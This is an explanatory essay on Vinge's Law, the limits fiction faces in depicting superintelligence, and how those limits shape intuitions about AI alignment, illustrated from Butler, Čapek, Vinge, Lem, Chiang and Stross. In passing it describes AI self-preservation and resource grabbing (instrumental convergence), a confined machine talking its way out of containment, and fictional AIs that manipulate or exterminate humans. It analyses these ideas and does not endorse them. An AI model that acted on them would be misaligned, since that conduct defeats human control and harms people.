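# How science fiction's difficulty in depicting superintelligence shaped intuitions about AI alignment

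## What are superintelligence and alignment, and why would stories affect how people think about them?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Science fiction has featured such minds for generations, most often as computers or robots. Its writers have long complained that they cannot portray one properly, because an author has to think of every clever idea before a character can have it. To get around this, they hide the superior mind, weaken it, make it kind, or open the story long after it has gone.

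Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Many people who worry about alignment encountered artificial minds in films and novels well before they read about them in technical papers. Whether the conventions of those stories shaped what these people expect is a question for literary history and psychology, and lately also for machine learning, because AI systems learn from text that includes the stories.

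### The terms

A superintelligence would outperform every human across many fields. A machine that was a better chess player, chemist, lawyer and general than any human would qualify, but a program that beats every grandmaster at chess and can do nothing else does not.

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its owners meant it to pursue. Suppose a hotel chain tells a system to raise its review scores, and the system gets the bad reviews deleted. The scores rise, but the hotels are as bad as before. That system is misaligned, though it need not be malicious or even malfunctioning. The statistician I. J. Good stated the goal of alignment decades before anyone called it that. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that machines would one day design better machines, leading to either utopia or human extermination, and wrote that the important thing would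 be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two arguments for why misalignment in a very capable machine might be a catastrophe and not just a nuisance.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might become a brilliant physicist, because physics helps with the counting, and never come to find the counting pointless. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine can be highly intelligent without recognizing that its goal is a waste of time. Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those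 that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and his planning is what matters to anyone in his way. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might be unable to grasp them and still plan just as well.

The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. It has exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that simple goals like counting grains of sand would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and the thesis doesn't depend on it.

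Instrumental convergence is the argument that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to protect itself and gain resources. A machine built to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if someone switches it off, and more if it has more computers. A machine built to make paperclips has the same reasons to stay on and gain resources. Limiting the goal may not do much to prevent this. A machine meant to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made exactly 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it values to do so.

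Bostrom disliked calling these reasons "drives" because they are not urges. Most people have good reason to file tax returns, he pointed out, but nobody has a drive to file them. He also acknowledged that the case for endless expansion weakens if the machine has no easy way to gather resources or faces rivals as strong as itself, and that we can know a machine has reason to acquire resources without knowing what it will do to get them.

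### From Butler to Good

The idea that machines will overtake people is older than the computer, and it began as something close to satire. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler applied evolution to machinery, describing the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and humans as the breeders of their own successor. He expected this successor to be morally better than its makers: "No evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". It would keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because machines need human hands to reproduce. That reason for kindness is instrumental and would disappear if machines stopped needing people. Butler partly recognized this, since he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive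 organs of their own. Although he had predicted a fairly comfortable servitude, he ended the letter by demanding immediate "war to the death" against every machine.

Butler recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the novel to be written. In the story, a learned professor's book frightens a country into destroying all machinery that has been in use for less than 271 years. His arguments, which fill the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, are darker than the letter. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and he doubts it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense. He also supposes that a new kind of mind may arise, so foreign that human experience would not help us conceive of it. Novelists later faced this difficulty when they tried to depict such minds. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965),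 galactic society bans AI after the "Butlerian Jihad", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry identifies as an allusion to Butler.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and appeared in English in 1923, turned the overtaking into a plot. Jerz (1999) credits Čapek's brother Josef with coining "robot", from a Czech word for drudgery or servitude, and notes that these robots are not metal. The factory grows them from a chemical substitute for living matter and sells them by the thousand as highly intelligent workers with no soul. Helena Glory, a humanitarian visitor, wants them to be more like people, and the factory's physiologist secretly alters the formula for a few hundred of them, who then lead a world revolt. The robots kill every human except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. Only then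 do they discover that he does not know how to make more robots. In the last scene, two humanised robots, one male and one female, turn out to have "a bit of Adam and Eve in them".

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The novelist Vernor Vinge later used the term "singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human minds make the future impossible to extrapolate. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that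 hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (the passage is reproduced in *Good 1964*, on the blog flyingpenguin). Despite this concern about control, Good's paper begins by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early.

### Why an invented machine can pass for a precedent

Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so someone trying to imagine how one would behave may well think of a film.

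People often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973). In one test, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. The paper's explanation is that words are much easier to recall by their first letter than by their third. The heuristic usually works because common things are usually easy to recall, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. An online essay, also called *Availability*, describes a 1978 study in which people thought homicide was a more common cause of death than suicide, when suicide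 was twice as common. The essay's suggested reason is that people talk more about murders.

People can't count takeovers by superintelligent machines as they can letters and deaths. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge the likelihood of such events by constructing scenarios. If no reasonable story leading to the event comes to mind, it seems impossible. If one story is especially compelling, the event seems likely, and other stories become harder to imagine, particularly ones that end differently. They mentioned that a viewer's estimate of the likelihood of accidental nuclear war rises after a film that vividly portrays one. They also cited a study in which people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods unlike those that had already happened.

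These remarks fit superintelligence closely, but they come from the least tested part of the paper. The nuclear film example rests on what many readers "must have noticed", not on an experiment. A film also differs from their other example, the overturned car by the roadside, because the audience knows it is made up. Viewers might discount it for that reason, or even overcorrect and dismiss the whole danger as the kind of thing that happens in films. The availability heuristic therefore makes it plausible that stories influence beliefs about AI, but the size and even the direction of that influence still need to be measured.

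### Five intuitions

An alignment intuition is a belief about how a powerful AI would behave that someone holds before examining any argument for it. Such a belief may be true. The five below are common in fiction, and each is hard to reconcile with at least one of the arguments above.

1. A dangerous machine hates us. Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* films, is the usual picture. Instrumental convergence requires no hatred: to a machine with some unrelated goal, Bostrom notes, human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

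2. The contest would be close enough to win. A plot needs an enemy that its heroes can resist. Good's machine, by definition, surpasses people at strategy along with everything else. Psychology may favour this intuition even without help from stories, since Tversky and Kahneman suspected that players of games routinely credit an opponent with less initiative and imagination than themselves. The off switch belongs here too. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing pictured people keeping the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, and feeling "greatly humbled" all the same.

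3. Goodness comes with intelligence. Butler's serene machines had it in 1863, and the Minds that run the Culture, the utopian civilisation of Iain M. Banks's novels, have it still. The orthogonality thesis denies that the one brings the other. Good behaviour is weak evidence as well, because a machine may cooperate only for as long as cooperation serves its goal.

4. People survive the disaster and rebuild. Somebody has to be left for the story to follow. Even Čapek, who killed all of humanity but one man, ended with a new couple setting out. A machine with a use for unlimited resources has no particular reason to leave survivors, or ruins for them to live in.

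5. Danger begins when the machine becomes self-aware. In *R.U.R.* the trouble starts once some robots acquire something like a soul, and the professor in *Erewhon* spends pages on whether a steam engine might be conscious. Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not mention consciousness at all. A system that plans well enough could be dangerous with no inner life whatever.

### Three claims, and what would support them

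Three claims are easy to confuse: that fiction is full of such machines, that fiction is why people think this way, and that people think this way because writers could not portray anything smarter. Each needs different evidence.

The modest claim is that stories supply images and words, and quotation is enough to establish it. The word "robot" is one example. Another is the end of Turing's radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), where he told listeners to expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon". But Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in the last sentence, as an illustration, after he had already argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits on one another. Someone who borrows an image from a story may already have held the belief it illustrates.

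Showing that stories change beliefs requires comparing people who have encountered a story with similar people who have not. Ideally, researchers would assign the story at random and question both groups beforehand, immediately afterwards, and again some months later. A survey might find that fans of killer-robot films worry more about AI, but it couldn't show whether the films caused the worry or worried people chose the films. Evidence about AI researchers will always be weaker, because nobody can rerun their careers without science fiction. The available evidence is testimony, changes of mind that can be dated, and arguments in which only a story fills a gap in the reasoning.

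The claim that the difficulty of depiction is the cause needs the most evidence. Stories have other reasons to contain beatable, resentful machines: drama depends on conflict, a human actor is cheap, and tales of rebellious servants are far older than computing. To single out the difficulty, we would want writers' own accounts of what they tried to write and could not, along with a pattern across many stories in which the conventions are strong where the machine is supposed to be far above us and weak where it is merely our equal. *R.U.R.* doesn't fit the simplest version of that pattern. Its robots, in Jerz's summary, "remember everything, and think of nothing new", and Čapek said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He had no superior mind to portray, yet his play still has the dangerous awakening and the fresh start after the catastrophe, so the difficulty of writing a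 character cleverer than himself cannot explain why he included them.

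## Why can a writer not show a mind much smarter than their own?

Vernor Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in 1966, follows Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee to whom surgeons have given roughly human intelligence and a radio link to an enormous database. By accident, the link also gives him access to the US government's secret files. Norman works out who the Soviet spies in town are and runs to them for help, but the army catches him near the edge of the link's limited range. He knows vastly more than any reader but reasons about as well as one. The blog The Alexandrian describes these limits as Vinge's way of approaching a superhuman mind without having to portray it.

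The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he did try something similar. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and the passage is reproduced in *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

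He learned from the letter to keep superior minds offstage or cut them down to a manageable size. But he had started with a plain extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Once such minds existed, he thought, everyone would face the problem he had faced with his story, because the old models would stop working and the world would pass beyond human understanding.

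Vinge's account is direct testimony that the difficulty of depiction changed what a writer wrote. But he published it some twenty years after "Bookworm, Run!", when he had already built a theory on the incident, and Campbell may just have been trying to reject a beginner kindly. Still, Campbell had met the problem himself. Vinge mentions Campbell's story "The Idealists" as an example of supermen in disguise.

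### The opaque wall

Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used "singularity" in this sense on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence might come from a computer or network that "wakes up", from an interface so close that user and machine amount to one superior mind, or from biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

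Vinge's reasoning starts with speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can try things out in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster than we do would be as far from us as we are from the animals, and Good's intelligence explosion would follow. Vinge thought the most disturbing consequence, which Good had passed over, was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

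Vinge suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel this, because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do. They could once place incomprehensible beings millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and that wall was close. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond it, which Vinge found sad. He told Blaschke that he liked both rigorous science and stories of grand sweep, but that the two now conflicted because neither he nor his readers were post-human.

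The image of the wall covers three difficulties. Campbell's letter was about invention, since the author can't think of what the superior mind would do. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge described a difficulty of comprehension. Mark Twain, brought to the present, would understand it in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. The wall itself is about forecasting, since nobody can work out what sort of world comes next. Each difficulty can occur without the others. A reader who would never have found a brilliant chess move can often see why it was brilliant once somebody explains it, so an audience may be able to understand a move that the author could not have invented.

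### Vinge's Law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written fiction as well as extensive work on AI alignment, stated Vinge's lesson as a rule he called Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

Suppose a novelist writes about a machine escaping from a locked laboratory. A machine much smarter than the novelist would choose a better plan than any the novelist could think of. But the novelist has to think of the plan in the book, so it can't be the one such a machine would choose. The novelist can call the plan brilliant and show the guards being impressed by it, but that doesn't make the plan any better.

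Vinge's 1993 paper also considers a locked-up machine. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house and communicating with masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge did not say what the advice would be. His argument against relying on confinement works without it, but a novel about the same escape would be missing a central part of its plot.

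### Knowing who will win

Vingean uncertainty means becoming less sure of a clever agent's exact actions while becoming more sure of the outcome (Arbital, *Vingean uncertainty*). The standard example is chess, where confidence in the outcome can be given a number.

The Elo system gives every player a rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

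E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For equal players *d* is 0, and E comes out at 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points the exponent is −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the weaker player should expect to collect about one point, from a single win or a couple of draws. Players that far apart don't meet often in serious tournaments, so the exact figure is something of an extrapolation, but nobody would bet on the weaker one.

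The weaker player can't reliably predict the stronger player's next move. White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, and someone with no idea which one White will choose could give each a probability of 5 per cent. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the move. Later in the game a decent amateur will do better, because some replies are forced and others are obvious. But anyone who could always predict the stronger player's move could play just as well, so the 800-point rating gap would not exist.

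Arbital illustrates how odd this is with RandomBlue, an imaginary counterpart to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecasts of the next move are therefore the same for both programs, but your forecasts of the result are completely different. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue plays one, you expect to win sooner, because the move is probably a blunder. An author who wants a machine to surprise the reader, but can't find a surprising move as good as Deep Blue's, has to write one like RandomBlue's and declare that it worked.

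None of this is unique to superhuman minds. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. One commenter on the essay objected that the same is true of a thermostat, which will keep the room at 20°C even though nobody can say in advance when the heating will come on. The commenter was right that there is nothing mysterious about this, but in both cases the observer mainly lacks information. A perfect weather forecast would go a long way towards predicting the thermostat, and Yudkowsky could predict the turns if he knew his friend's usual route. In chess, a master's opponent already sees the whole board and still can't predict the master's moves.

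The confidence has limits too. You have to know what the other side wants, and the game must leave room for skill. At noughts and crosses, most adults can force a draw even against a superintelligence. How much room the real world leaves is open to dispute, and there is no Elo rating for a machine playing against humanity. Arbital argues, though, that some things are predictable even when the goal is unknown. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Instrumental convergence rests on the same kind of inference.

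Vingean uncertainty gives AI researchers a technical problem, which is how an AI could trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee. It is also a bigger problem for novelists than for essayists. Bostrom can argue that a paperclip-making machine would have reason to take our resources without describing how it would take them, because his argument is about the outcome. A novelist needs a plot, and so has to describe what the machine tries first, who notices, what they do about it and why that fails. Fiction therefore has to supply in detail the part that is hardest to know, and any expectations readers take from stories come largely from that part.

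### Ways round the law

The argument for Vinge's Law wrongly assumes that author and character face the same problem under the same conditions. Most tricks for writing clever characters exploit the differences between their situations.

The simplest way to write a character smarter than oneself is to spend more time on a problem than the character does. According to Arbital, the novelist Larry Niven has pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This only makes the character faster. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that it would tell us much about the strong kind. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give a sped-up dog's mind one human insight. He also observed that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind. He gave no reason, but one may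 be that the weak kind is what a patient author can write.

Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters describes three more devices. First, an author can plant the means of a solution in an earlier chapter. If a machine escapes its laboratory through a maintenance hatch that the author slipped into chapter two, the machine seems to have noticed everything, even though the author only had to invent the hatch. Second, an author can set only puzzles the character can solve, while the character appears to be handling whatever problems happen to arise. Third, an author can decide that a plan that sounds good will work, though outside fiction such plans often fail for reasons nobody thought of.

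Yudkowsky concludes that these devices let an author get somewhat more intelligence out than they put in, but that "You cannot get something for nothing." The decree seems the most likely of them to mislead, because it makes a superior mind look like one whose elaborate schemes always succeed. A mind that really was superior might prefer plans in which very little could go wrong, but those would be dull to read about.

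Professional writers give each other similar advice. The *Writing Excuses* podcast episode *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are* recommends borrowing knowledge from experts and having the other characters react as if this one is very smart. Those reactions tell readers that the character is smart without making the character any smarter. Borrowing, however, can get around the law. A novelist who barely knows the rules of chess could copy out one of Deep Blue's games, and the book would contain genuine superhuman chess. But this works only when someone or something has already done the thinking, and nobody has a superintelligence to copy from.

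### Golem and Greco

Stanisław Lem and Ted Chiang both tried to depict such a mind directly. The narrator of Lem's *Golem XIV*, which he began publishing in 1973 and completed in 1981, is a supercomputer that the American military built to plan its wars. It loses interest in strategy and lectures scientists instead. The book consists mainly of two lectures, one about humanity and one about Golem itself, with forewords and an afterword by fictional experts. In the first lecture, Golem argues that living things exist to pass on the genetic code, and that evolution's designs have become worse over time. It considers an alga that lives directly on sunlight better engineered than the animals that came later.

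Golem's lecture is good, and readers can judge it because the whole argument is on the page. But the argument is Lem's own, and he had already mocked evolution's workmanship in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). A lecture needs no plot, so he never had to invent a superhuman move. He could give the machine the best ideas he had gathered over many years and let it deliver them without hesitation. Lem asserts the ways Golem surpasses him but doesn't show them. Golem tells its audience that it has to simplify itself to talk to them. A still more powerful computer, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people at all, and in the end Golem falls silent too, leaving the experts to guess why.

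The narrator of Chiang's "Understand" (1991), Leon Greco, suffers brain damage after nearly drowning under ice, and doctors treat him with an experimental hormone that makes him steadily more intelligent. At first, Chiang can show how clever Leon is. Leon works out why the CIA has become interested in him, steals another dose of the hormone and keeps ahead of the agents, and a reader can follow and admire each step. Later, Leon becomes more intelligent than Chiang can demonstrate. He designs his own language because the existing ones are inadequate, but none of it appears in the story. He says that he can perceive the workings of his own mind, and readers have to take his word for it.

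The climax is a duel with Reynolds, another patient, who wants to save the world, while Greco mostly wants understanding for its own sake. Reynolds wins by saying one word, the story's title. The word triggers a series of perceptions that he had planted earlier in Greco's mind, each harmless alone, and when Greco grasps how they fit together, his mind dissolves. This is Yudkowsky's first device, the solution planted in advance, except that the reader never gets to inspect what was planted and so has no idea how the word works.

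Both stories convincingly show intelligence somewhat above the ordinary human level, but beyond that they only report it. The same may be true of *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel that runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, which Vinge called probably the most courageous walk into the singularity. Vinge told Lightspeed that Stross said he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what the world would be like by the time the novel reached the 2070s. A few ambitious stories can't prove that nobody will ever do better, but they suggest that Vinge was not just making excuses for one bad manuscript.

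### "The rapture for nerds"

Some critics think the singularity is a religious idea in technical language. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called it "nothing more, or less, than the rapture for nerds", a phrase usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. The magazine listed failed predictions. The computer scientist Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human's work within twenty years, and his colleague Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that general machine intelligence would arrive in three to eight years. The magazine also objected that Vinge used stories to support his forecast, as when he cited Greg Bear's fiction for the idea that everything might change within hours. It complained, too, that science fiction writers skip the moment when a machine mind comes into being. Vinge's own *True Names* (1981) takes only a few paragraphs near the end to explain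 that the first self-aware program grew by accident from a leftover piece of government security software.

The objection to using stories as evidence is fair, but the technical argument is out of date. It relied on the claim that AI research was producing only better specialised systems, and a single model can now write poetry, software and mathematics. Both objections concern a forecast, not Vinge's Law, which would hold even if nobody ever built a machine smarter than a person. Similarly, a mediocre poet writing a novel about a great poet can't produce the great poet's masterpieces, whether or not that poet ever existed.

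Other critics accepted that superhuman minds might come but denied that they would make the future especially hard to foresee. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen people, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson himself objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of abstract thought, which people are capable of. We already know a good deal about minds in general and could learn more, so he expected our view of the future to grow gradually less clear the further ahead we look, as it always has. He also thought that the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from thinking about what might come after the singularity. Bostrom argued that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason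 to try to make it turn out well, because we couldn't tell what any present action would lead to.

In his reply, Vinge weakened the claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked speculating about the results, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson found it hard to object much to the new wording. A friend of Vinge's in robotics had given him another answer, that the future would be intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence was rising with it. The friend said he intended to be one of those people.

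Hanson's argument is a good reply to the opaque wall, and it should encourage anyone who wants to reason about alignment. It helps a novelist much less, because understanding how a mind chooses its actions isn't enough to predict them. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves because they had written the procedure, but they still couldn't predict which moves it would make.

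## How do stories keep superintelligence out of sight?

Most writers never try to portray a superintelligent character like Golem or Greco. Instead, they arrange the plot to keep the superior mind out of view. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the singularity lists several ways to do this, and Vinge used at least four. He told Strange Horizons that the prospect of superhuman minds had put "a powerful constraint on how I write stories", and he named two "obvious work-arounds". One is a disaster that sets technology back to a level he could describe. The other is an invented law of nature that limits technology.

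This is hindsight, like his story about Campbell's letter, but it names particular conventions that he adopted because of the difficulty.

Even when a story hides a superintelligent machine, readers can draw conclusions about it from who is alive, what still works and what people fear. Those conclusions vary with how the story hides the machine.

### Stopping before the takeoff

The easiest method is to end the book before the machine surpasses humans. Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) takes place in a near-future San Diego with intelligence drugs, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a wearable internet. A character called Rabbit appears only as an avatar, and SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* notes that Vinge never settles whether Rabbit is an AI.

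Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* stops early enough that he can write Rabbit as a cheeky, very capable hacker, which a clever human author can do. Readers never find out what Rabbit is, or what it would be like ten years later. They see intelligence officers hire it, argue with it and, when it frightens them, cripple it by revoking the digital certificates it depends on. That might be a fair picture of an early AI. But a story that stops early shows the machine only at its weakest, so readers could easily come away thinking that the contest between humans and AI is close enough for humans to win.

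### Watching from below

An older method is to show the change through someone who can't follow it. In James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), a cat and some rodents become intelligent before the human characters do. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), some witnesses are immune to a biological transformation that is remaking everyone else.

Stross extended this method to the whole solar system in *Accelerando*. Its nine chapters, in parts titled "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", follow one family and its robot cat, Aineko. The daughter, Amber, grows up with half her mind running on processors outside her skull, and even she soon becomes outdated. Between the family scenes, Stross places bulletins on the state of the solar system. The online essay *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* reprints many of them.

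The bulletins give the computing power per gram of the solar system and a running tally of the planets that machines have dismantled to make more computers, but they don't explain what the resulting minds, the Vile Offspring, are thinking. One bulletin addresses the reader as a tapeworm whose thousand neurons can't help it follow its host's conversation. Another is a leaflet for historical people whom the great minds have recreated and then dumped on Saturn. It says that nobody knows why, and lists several guesses, including revenge and the study of history. Ordinary humans can't take part in the new economy without surgery that removes much of what makes them human.

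This is one of the more honest methods, since Stross keeps reminding readers how much they are missing. But it still needs a family to follow, and the family is there in the last chapter. The essay presented the novel as about the most optimistic future that seemed coherent without a powerful friendly AI in charge, though the essayist doubted that people would survive as well as they do in the book. Stross replied in the comments that they don't. Most of humanity is dead by chapter 8. Aineko is an AI that has found humans easier to manipulate when it looks like a pet, and the "survivors" in the final chapter are simulations that it runs for its own reasons. The essayist replied that they had missed or forgotten this. Stross wrote more bluntly on the forum Hacker News, as cstross, that by the end "our entire species is extinct".

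Someone who thinks about AI risk, and had recently gone through the book to compile extracts, remembered survivors where the author had written an extinction. One reader's lapse doesn't prove much, and the essayist was already sceptical of the happy version. But it shows how the method can leave readers thinking that people survive and rebuild even when the author intends the reverse, because the story had to have characters and they looked like survivors.

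### Missing the moment

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skips the singularity. The novel depends on "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stops. *Vernor Vinge’s Marooned in Realtime (2009)* explains that in *The Peace War* (1984), where Vinge introduced bobbles, people mainly use them to control the planet. In the sequel, people also use them as one-way time machines, sealing themselves in and coming out when the bobble expires.

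Some time in the twenty-third century, everyone outside the bobbles vanishes, and the few people inside come out to an empty Earth. According to Kirkus Reviews, fifty million years from now Yelen Korolev is trying to gather the remaining humans into a lasting society, against the wishes of many of them. Even Tunç Blumenthal, who left later than the others, missed the disappearance.

Vinge wrote the book because he wondered what had happened to everybody, according to a review by the Libertarian Futurist Society (1987). He doesn't answer the question, and the survivors can't test their theories. In his afterword, Vinge wondered whether the same change had already overtaken other species in the universe, which might be why we hear nothing from them.

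He gives the reader a smaller mystery instead. Someone murdered Yelen's partner, Marta, by leaving her behind when the rest of the group jumped forward in time, so she lived out her life alone. A detective can solve that crime because the killer is human and had human reasons. The satisfying solution makes it easier to forgive him for leaving the bigger question open.

Still, the empty Earth encourages the Encyclopedia's reading that humanity "vanished into Transcendence". There are no signs of slaughter, and the planet is intact, with forests and animals. Instrumental convergence suggests that a superior mind would find some use for the Earth, but Vinge needed somewhere for his characters to live, so whatever took humanity away left the planet behind. A reader could conclude that very great intelligence is harmless, or at least uninterested in us, and that there will be people left to start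 again.

### A speed limit on thought

Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) includes superintelligences but keeps them at a distance by changing physics. In the novel, how well anything can think depends on where in the galaxy it is. Near the centre are the Unthinking Depths, where even human intelligence is impossible. Next comes the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. Nothing there travels faster than light, and no machine can become superhuman. Further out, in the Beyond, ships are faster and machines are smarter. Past that is the Transcend, where godlike minds called Powers live.

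In *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, Brown (2017) presents the Zones as Vinge's solution to the problem of a future he could not describe. When the science fiction convention Norwescon asked Vinge about the Zones, he himself called them "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

The plot begins when a human expedition opens an ancient archive at the edge of the Transcend and revives a malign intelligence, later known as the Blight. A ship escapes with the expedition's children and something that might stop the Blight. The ship lands on a planet of doglike animals, the Tines, which reach human intelligence only in packs of about five to eight. Much of the book is about a war between two factions of Tines, each of which has one of the children.

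The Tines show that Vinge could depict very strange minds. Six dogs can make up a single person, whose character changes when one of them dies, and he describes such people from the inside for hundreds of pages. He could do that because a pack is roughly as clever as its author. The Powers are far cleverer, and readers mostly know them by reputation. One of them, Old One, talks to the librarian Ravna Bergsndot by using a man, Pham Nuwen, as a kind of terminal, and she goes on a date with him before she finds this out.

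The Zones hide the Powers and also remove most of their reasons to bother anyone. One commenter on the *Accelerando* essay pointed out that Powers can't enter the slower regions without dying, and that they usually burn out or disappear within a couple of decades, so conquest gains them little. The Blight is an exception because it seems to enjoy doing terrible things to lesser minds, even when this is inefficient. Vinge therefore replaces the danger Bostrom describes, in which a machine uses us up while pursuing something else, with malice. A reader could learn that the dangerous machine is the one that hates us, and that it can be beaten because there is a Countermeasure to find. The stakes are still high, since the Blight absorbs millions of civilisations first.

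Vinge went further in the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), by setting all of it in the Slow Zone. *A Finite Future* (2011), a review, notes how unusual it is for a space epic to take place where technological progress comes to an end, and traces the idea to Vinge's belief in the singularity. Vinge expected superhuman machines by 2030, but his characters never get them. They never learn about the Zones either, so as far as they can tell, such machines turned out to be impossible.

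### The machine that went away

Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) begins after its superintelligence has come and gone. In the late twenty-first century, an AI called the Eschaton appears so suddenly that people learn of it only when it removes nine-tenths of them from the Earth, scattering them across thousands of light years and sending some into the past. It leaves them one commandment, never to travel back in time. According to Paul Lucas's review in Strange Horizons, the Eschaton obliterates any civilisation that even experiments with time travel.

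The story takes place about three hundred years later. The New Republic, a stuffy society modelled on Victorian England, sends a battle fleet against a mysterious visitor that has been giving its colonists any technology they ask for in exchange for stories. The admirals plan to travel into the past so that they arrive before the enemy is ready. This gets the Eschaton's attention because anyone who can change the past might prevent it from ever existing, which Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity!* gives as its motive. The Eschaton acts through a human agent, already aboard as an engineer, rather than appearing in person.

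This arrangement lets Stross have a superintelligence in his universe and still write a spy novel with warships. Readers see what the Eschaton forbids and what it does to those who disobey, but they never see it think or learn what it wants to do with its existence.

The Eschaton's one rule fits instrumental convergence well, since it protects the Eschaton's existence. By the same argument, the Eschaton should gather resources, but it leaves hundreds of worlds to the humans, which is convenient for the plot. The novel leaves no doubt that people would lose a fight with the Eschaton, but readers might well think that a superior mind would make its demands clear, keep them few and leave us alone if we complied. Once again people survive the upheaval and rebuild, this time because the machine has resettled them.

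### After the war

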